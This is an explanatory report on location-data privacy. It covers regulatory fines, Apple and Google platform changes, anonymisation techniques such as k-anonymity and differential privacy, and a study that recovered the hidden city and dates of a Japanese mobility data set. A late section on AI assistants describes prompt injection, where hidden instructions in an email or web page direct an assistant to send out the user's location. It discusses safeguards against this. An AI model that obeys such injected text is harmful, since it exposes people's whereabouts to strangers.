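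California reached its own settlement with General Motors on 8 May 2026 for $12.75 million, a state record for a privacy case, according to Technology Law Updates. Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026) reports that the settlement also concerned the sharing of location and driving data.

These orders came after the data had spread. They can stop a company from doing the same again, and several require the company to delete old data, but buyers may keep copies. The orders bind only the companies named in them, so a competitor can continue until the FTC investigates it too, though an order may deter it.

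### The fines against AT&T and Verizon

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, enforces a more specific law that requires them to protect customers' confidential information. In April 2024 the FCC fined the four phone companies in the Missouri sheriff's case nearly $200 million in total, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. It found that they had kept selling access to customers' locations without reasonable safeguards even after learning of the sheriff's searches.

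AT&T and Verizon argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before an agency could fine them. In 2025, one federal appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine and another upheld Verizon's. The U.S. Supreme Court took both cases and ruled in June 2026. It considered how the FCC may impose fines, not whether the companies had shared locations lawfully.

The procedure affects how quickly a regulator can respond. The FCC issued its fines about six years after the sheriff's searches became public, and the litigation took another two years. The phone companies had ended the programmes by then, and a fine could not recover the location data they had already sold.

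## Technical ways to collect and reveal less

If a phone never sends its location, companies have no location data from it to sell. Organizations can also protect data after collecting it, either while storing it or before publishing it. These later protections are often necessary because many services can't run without location, but most of the protections sacrifice some accuracy or convenience.

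### Fewer records from the phone

The simplest protection is to refuse an app access to location. Apps that do need a location can often work with an approximate one. A navigation app needs the exact position, but only during the journey. Apple told Krebs on Security that iPhone users have to switch location services on, and can then give each app precise, approximate or one-time access.

A single app can expose a person's location even if they have made careful choices elsewhere. Officer Justyna Maloney's records in Babel Street's system probably came from the app of the department store Macy's. Macy's said that customers opt in to the app's location feature, that it shares locations with a limited number of partners, and that it has no connection with Babel Street. If so, the data must have passed through at least one company in between, and Maloney had no practical way of finding out which.

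Bidders in advertising auctions can still see a phone's internet address when its user refuses location access. MacRumors (2025) reports that Gravy Analytics, a broker that collected data through such auctions, had records from the iPhone apps Tinder and FlightRadar, though the apps' makers had no direct relationship with it.

Disabling the advertising ID makes it harder to join records from different apps. Android users can delete theirs, and iPhone users can refuse apps access to it. The US security agencies NSA and CISA have recommended disabling the ID for years, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office, though the American military was slow to do so on its own phones. Even with the ID disabled, an app with permission to use location can still send location data labelled with an account number or another identifier. Resetting the ID protects less than disabling it, because the new trace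 includes the same home and workplace as the old one, so a broker can match the two.

### What Apple's tracking prompt changed

Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app can't get the phone's advertising ID. PPC Land, a digital advertising trade publication, cites an estimate that the share of American users whom advertisers could track this way fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. The estimate measures access to the ID, not how much location data was on sale.

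The most direct evidence about location comes from Atlas, the company suing brokers under Daniel's Law. Atlas estimated from the data sets it acquired that it could locate about 80% of Android phones but only 25% of iPhones. Krebs on Security attributes the gap to Apple's prompt. The estimate has clear weaknesses because Atlas has an interest in showing how exposed people are, many of its data sets contained old IDs, and it gave no figures from before 2021. iPhone owners may also use different apps. Still, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if the prompt reduced tracking.

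Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, found that the prompt reduced fraud complaints, especially those involving misuse of personal information, and that sensitive data became more expensive at the same time. The price increase is also consistent with a shortage. Their study covers personal data in general, so it supports the claim about location only indirectly.

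Some companies found other ways to get the data. An app maker can send its users' locations from its own servers to a broker's instead of putting the broker's SDK into the app. 9to5Mac reports that these transfers appear to happen out of the app stores' view.

Developers also report collecting more data. PPC Land describes a July 2026 study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, who followed apps that were in Apple's store in 2021 and still there in 2025. The share that declared collecting data linked to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Part of that rise may come from developers declaring what they were already doing, because most apps had no privacy label in 2021 and 85% had one by 2025. A comparison within 2025 partly avoids this problem. That year, 37% of the other apps, most of them launched after the prompt, declared such data, compared with 25% of the older group. Newer apps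 may differ in other ways, though, and the labels rely on developers' honesty.

Apple's tracking prompt is about to change in Germany. Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe* reports that the competition authority made Apple's proposed changes binding in August 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out. Regulators in several countries had objected that the prompt burdens other companies more than Apple. More people may agree to tracking if the new wording is less discouraging.

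Zach Edwards, a security analyst who has studied the trade in location data, told Krebs on Security that the risks will remain until Apple and Google permanently turn off their advertising IDs. Doing so would protect people who never change their settings, but brokers would still receive locations from apps that use their own identifiers.

### Google moves location history onto phones

Google announced in December 2023 that it would stop keeping Location History, now called Timeline, on its own servers and store it on each user's phone. Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* also promised optional backups, encrypted so that Google can't read them, and automatic deletion after three months, down from 18, for people who switch the feature on for the first time. The Hacker News' *Google Maps Timeline Data to be Stored Locally on Your Device* (2024) gives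 1 December 2024 as the planned date for the move, which ran into 2025.

The change ended the kind of search police used in *Chatrie*, because Google can no longer look through everyone's records at once. Police who want to see Ana's Timeline now need her phone, so they must have some reason to investigate her before they know where she was. Had the change already been made, police in *Chatrie* would have had to find the 19 phones first.

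The drawbacks for users were small. Timeline no longer works on a computer, and people who ignored Google's notices could lose some or all of their old records.

The data is now easier to reach for anyone who can unlock the phone, whether a jealous partner or an officer with a warrant for the device. Google's help page for Android also says that users must turn off automatic deletion before they can turn on backup. Someone who wants a backup in case they lose their phone therefore has to give up automatic deletion. It is strange to force this choice on people, since both features are supposed to protect them.

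The move also covers only one of the ways a phone reveals its location. A separate Google setting, Web & App Activity, can save a rough location with a person's searches. Other apps still collect the phone's location themselves, and the phone company knows which tower it is using.

The privacy group EPIC was sceptical because, in its view, Google had failed to keep promises it made in 2022 about location data. In January 2024, EPIC and another group asked the FTC to investigate. On-device storage partly answers this criticism. If a company never receives the records, its users don't have to trust it to find and erase every copy, though they still have to trust that the software works as described.

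### Keeping records for less time

Cutting retention from 18 months to three removes five-sixths of the history that a thief, a court or a partner could obtain. It protects Ana's old address, a past relationship and last year's visit to a clinic. It does little to hide her present routine, because a few weeks of records are enough to find her home and workplace. To hide routines as well, a company would have to delete its records within days.

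Deleting data protects it from a leak only if the deletion happens first. The FTC ordered Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data, but hackers had probably already broken into the company's systems, according to MacRumors.

### Coarser places and groups of people

Someone who publishes location data can make it coarser, for example by replacing coordinates with a grid square and exact times with the hour. This hides where a person lives if the square contains a thousand flats, but not if it contains a single farm. Even when the data is coarse, a few points from each person's trace can be enough to single out nearly everyone in a large data set.

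k-anonymity adjusts the level of detail to the number of people present. A data set or request is k-anonymous if each person is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, so with k = 20 an observer can narrow a record down to 20 people and no further. *Time-Efficient Locally Relevant Geo-Location Privacy Protection* (2024) credits Gruteser and Grunwald with applying the idea to location. A service can enlarge the area around a user until it contains k people. It can also try to hide the user's position rather than their identity, by sending k − 1 false positions along with the real one.

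How well false positions hide the real one depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose Ana looks for an open pharmacy at 3 am and her phone sends five positions, four of them false. If the false ones are in a lake, two locked offices and a school, and the fifth is in a hospital, the hospital is obviously the real one. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues make this their main objection to k-anonymity in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012). An app can choose more plausible false positions, but it can't know everything that an observer knows.

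Even when the group is large enough, an observer can learn something private about the user. If all 20 people in an area are patients on a cancer ward, the observer learns that the user is on the ward without knowing which patient they are. An observer can also single someone out by comparing groups. Ana may be one of 20 people near her flat on Saturday night and one of 20 by the lake on Sunday morning, yet be the only person in both groups.

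### Totals and differential privacy

Many uses of location data don't require a record of each person's movements. A bus company needs to know how many people travel between two districts, not who they are. But even totals can reveal something about one person. If someone knows that exactly 40 people other than Ana ran by the lake, a published count of 41 runners reveals that Ana was there too.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The publisher adds random noise in such a way that, for every possible result,

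P(result with Ana's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Ana's data)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. P stands for probability, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the publisher chooses. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones, and the average error is 1/ε.

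Under differential privacy with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, no published count is more than twice as likely with Ana in the data as without her. The average error is 1.4 people, which hardly matters for a bus route with 400 passengers but makes a count of two nearly useless. Differential privacy therefore suits busy places better than quiet ones, where a person may be most exposed.

Publishing more totals requires more noise in each one. If the bus company publishes a count for every hour of the day, Ana's phone might appear in all 24. To limit the combined effect of those appearances to the same factor of two, the company has to make the noise in each count 24 times as large, which gives an average error of about 35 people.

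A company that advertises differential privacy should state what it protects, because the term covers different levels of protection. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) distinguishes several. User-level protection covers everything one person contributed and reduces accuracy the most. Location-level protection, the weakest form, covers one point in a trace and does not necessarily extend to the whole trace.

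Even strong differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about Ana, because it limits only what her own data adds to what they can learn. If the totals show that the hospital's car park empties at seven every morning, anyone who knows that she works nights there can guess when she leaves, and the guess would be just as good if she had left her phone at home.

Some publishers prefer to release artificial traces, generated by a model trained on real ones. These can be more useful than totals because they show whole journeys. But a model can memorise its training data. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* concludes that formal guarantees do not cover every kind of attack, so developers should also test such models by attacking them.

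### Noise for a single position

A search for nearby restaurants depends on where the user is, so totals cannot answer it. Ordinary differential privacy would be too strict for such a search. It would require any given reported position to be almost equally likely wherever the user was, whether in Paris or London, so the service could not give a useful answer.

Andrés and colleagues relaxed the rule so that it depends on distance. Their definition, geo-indistinguishability, requires that

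P(z if the user is at x) ≤ e^(ε·d) × P(z if the user is at x′)

where z is any position the phone might report, x and x′ are any two possible true positions, and d is the distance between them. Neighbouring places must produce similar reports, while distant ones may produce very different reports. An observer can then tell which city the user is in, but has trouble telling which street.

A phone can meet this requirement by adding noise with the density

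(ε² / 2π) · e^(−ε·r)

where r is the distance between the true position and the reported one. The phone picks a random direction and then a random distance, which averages 2/ε.

If the phone uses ε = ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre, its reported positions are off by about 290 metres on average. Three-quarters of them are within 390 metres of the true position, and 95% are within 690 metres.

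Any given report is at most four times as likely from one place as from another 200 metres away. If someone thought Ana was equally likely to have been at the hospital or at a bar 200 metres away, one report could make them at most 80% sure of either. The limit loosens with distance, to a factor of 16 at 400 metres and about 1,000 at one kilometre.

The phone can still list restaurants within 300 metres of the user by requesting everything within about a kilometre of the false position and discarding results that are too far from the user. The list is complete 95% of the time. In Paris this would use about 318 kilobytes of extra data per search, a trivial amount today. The phone must use the same search radius every time, because a radius that grew with the noise would reveal how far the user was from the false position.

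### A hundred reports from one home

The guarantee weakens quickly when a phone reports the same place repeatedly. If the phone adds fresh noise each time, the errors point in different directions, so averaging the reports mostly cancels them out. The more reports someone averages, the closer they get to the true position.

The table uses the same setting of ln 4 per 200 metres. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance, which is √6/ε for one report and is divided by the square root of the number of reports when there are more. For one report, it is somewhat larger than the average error of 290 metres because squaring gives more weight to large errors.

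| Independent reports from home | Typical error of their average | Limit for two places 200 metres apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 metres | Factor of 4 |
| 4 | 177 metres | Factor of 256 |
| 25 | 71 metres | Factor of about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 35 metres | Factor of about 10⁶⁰ |

A weather app that updates ten times a night would make 100 reports in ten nights. Their average would be accurate enough to identify Ana's block and perhaps the right entrance, so the formal guarantee would no longer protect her in practice.

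One remedy is to add more noise. To keep the original factor of four across 100 independent reports, the phone would need to add 100 times as much noise to each, which would move each point by about 29 kilometres on average. That might still be accurate enough for the weather forecast, but it would be too inaccurate for a restaurant search.

Another option is to draw the noise once and report the same false point whenever Ana is at home. An observer then learns nothing more by averaging the reports. But Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2013) point out in *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* that an unchanged report reveals that the user has not moved. An observer could therefore see when Ana was at home, though not which building was hers.

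Their own method is a compromise in which the phone predicts the user's position from points it has already reported, then runs a noisy test of whether the prediction is close enough. If the prediction passes, the phone reports it. If not, the phone draws new noise. The noise in the test hides whether the user has stayed still. On GPS traces from Beijing, the method reduced the average error by up to 40% and could cover 30 requests, enough for a full day. In one setting the error fell from 5 kilometres to 3, which is still far too large for finding a café.

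Other methods alter the whole trace. *INTACT* (2025) describes Promesse, which changes the timing so that a person seems to move at a constant speed and never stop. This hides how long Ana spent at the hospital but keeps the shape of her route, so a traffic planner could still use it. But it ruins the data for studying how long people stay in places, and a route that starts from the same block every day may still point to her home. Heat Map Confusion alters a person's trace until it resembles someone else's, which protects against matching but makes the trace less accurate.

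### How a Japanese data set lost its disguise

In *YJMob100K*, Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2024) published 75 days of movements by 100,000 users of Yahoo Japan's apps in a Japanese city, so that others could compare methods of predicting where people go. To protect the users, the team replaced coordinates with squares 500 metres wide and times with half-hour slots. They also withheld the city, the dates and the real position of the grid. An ethics board at New York University decided that the data did not count as research on human subjects, because the team had removed the dates and coordinates.

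Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered most of what the publishers had hidden.

| Withheld | Clue that remained | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| City | Where people were concentrated | Nagoya |
| Position and direction of the grid | Match with a public population map | The real location of each square |
| Dates | Weekly rhythm and extra days off | 15 September to 28 November 2019 |
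| A natural disaster on day 27 | A collapse in activity | Typhoon Hagibis |

To find the city, they compared the density of people in the data with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They tried eight orientations in case the publishers had rotated or mirrored the map. Nagoya was clearly the best match. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, a 2024 paper by Gergő Pintér, had already used density to identify the area.

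People's routines revealed the dates. Activity peaked sharply in the morning and evening on some days, as on commuting days, and rose and fell gently on others. This difference showed which days were weekends and which five weekdays were holidays, including one Tuesday. Only one stretch of the Japanese calendar between 2015 and 2024 fitted all five holidays, partly because it included a special holiday for the emperor's enthronement on 22 October 2019. Crowds at an exhibition centre on the days of the Nagoya Motor Show and other events confirmed the result.

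The publishers themselves had given a hint by telling users to leave out day 27 because of a natural disaster they did not name.

The disguise failed because removing the labels left the city's patterns in the data. Yabe and colleagues had checked the quality of their data by showing that it closely matched census figures, with a correlation of 0.967 across towns. That resemblance made the data useful for research, but it also made the city recognisable to anyone who could compare its shape with a map.

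Mishra and colleagues chose not to trace individuals and named no one, and they informed the publishers and data-protection authorities. The word "re-identifying" in their subtitle refers to places and dates, not to people. They describe the recovered positions as precise to the metre, but each record still gives only a 500-metre square. Two places and times were enough to single out about 97% of the people in the data, but a stranger who knew two such facts about a real person could not use them without knowing the real city and dates, which Mishra and colleagues recovered.

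The team then tested whether better safeguards would have protected the data. They first added geo-indistinguishable noise set for a radius of one kilometre. Nagoya was still the best match. This is not surprising, because they had compared the city in blocks 20 kilometres wide, and noise this small moves few people from one block to another. The noise had only a limited effect on the accuracy of guesses about where people lived.

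They also tried randomised response, in which each record shows the true square with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise a random one, where k is the number of squares. With strong protection (ε of 2 or less), the method hid many homes and workplaces but badly distorted the map of where people were. With weak protection (ε of 6 or more), the map was accurate again but so were the guesses about homes.

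The second result holds even though the individual records are still mostly false, because repeated records reveal the true location despite this kind of noise, just as they do despite averaging. If k is 40,000, the size of the full grid, and ε is 6, a record shows the true square only 1% of the time. If someone has 500 records from home, the true square would appear about five times, while only a handful of the false ones would appear even twice.

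Finally, the researchers shuffled the squares separately for each person, which destroyed the geography and made the data nearly useless for most research. Nagoya was still the best match, but a much weaker one.

The team did not test artificial traces or some newer methods that protect whole traces, partly because the latter need too much computing for a data set this large. Publishers can also avoid releasing traces. Yahoo Japan already required researchers to analyse its raw data on the company's own servers. It could have run the prediction contest there too, letting teams submit programs and returning only the scores. That would have been less convenient and harder for others to check, but outsiders would have had no traces to decode.

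### AI assistants with calendars, messages and locations

An AI assistant that can read Ana's calendar, messages and location has her shifts, her friends' names, the club's next meeting point and her address in one place. An outsider would have to collect these piece by piece, but someone who gained control of the assistant could ask it where she will be on Sunday.

Phones normally give permission to an app as a whole rather than for a particular task. An assistant that needs Ana's calendar once, to find a free evening, can therefore keep reading it every day. A better design would grant access for each task and then withdraw it. To tell Ana when to leave for work, the assistant needs her next shift, her current location and the traffic, but not last year's messages.

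Where possible, the phone should work out the answer to a question and send only that answer. If a friend's assistant asks whether Ana is free at ten on Sunday, her assistant can reply "no" without sending her rota. But someone who asked about each of the 168 hours in a week would have the whole rota, so the assistant also needs to limit how many questions it answers for one person.

When an AI model runs on a company's servers, sending it a detail creates another copy of that detail, but developers can leave some details out. In a test of location prediction in Shenzhen, Wang and colleagues removed device identifiers, coordinates, and home and workplace locations before sending anything to the models. They sent invented labels for places instead, with the type of place, the time of each visit and distances from the current position. The models could still use people's histories. However,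 a detailed timetable can be recognisable without coordinates, and the team did not test whether anyone could identify people from these requests.

Their results also show that developers need to test which details a task requires. Demographic details did not help the predictions, so an assistant has no good reason to send them. Removing distance raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points when the possible answers were nearby places, but lowered it by 22.3 points when they were popular places across the city.

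An assistant's memory also needs limits. It may store a note such as "works nights, runs by the lake on Sundays", which reveals more than most single location records and would remain after the location trace was deleted. If the provider trains on conversations, a later model may also retain some of the details, as mobility models do.

Assistants that act on their own create a further risk because they read text from strangers. An email or web page can contain hidden instructions to send the user's location somewhere, which is known as prompt injection. Training the model to ignore such instructions helps, but one mistake is enough to give away an address. It is safer for the surrounding software to block any message that contains a location until the user approves the recipient. Frequent requests annoy people, who may start to approve them without reading, so the software should ask only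 about new recipients or unusual details.

A user's own settings also don't stop someone else's assistant from searching for that user, and AI providers can't reliably prevent such searches.

### What personal settings can't change

Number-plate readers record a car even if its driver has turned off every location feature or isn't carrying a phone, and the driver cannot opt out. Only the operator can reduce what the cameras collect, for example by immediately deleting every plate that is not on a list of wanted vehicles, or by pointing the cameras away from doors and car parks.

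Other people's devices can also reveal where she is, as Justyna Maloney's phone revealed her husband's home in Babel Street's system. Krebs on Security concludes that even when someone is missing from such a system, at least some of their family are probably in it. A household is therefore about as well protected as the least careful person in it, who may be a child or a visitor.

Ana also depends on other people to limit what posts reveal about her. She can ask her running friends to leave out her name or post their pictures a day later, and the club could show its meeting point only to members. But they may forget or refuse, and face-recognition software can find her in a picture that nobody has labelled.

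Government records are the hardest to avoid. People have to give an address to vote, own a home, register a car or enrol in public health insurance, and giving a false one could be a crime. They can't control how an agency handles their records, but the agency can reveal less by leaving home addresses out of public registers, keeping health records in a separate system from immigration records, and logging every search so that someone can check it later.
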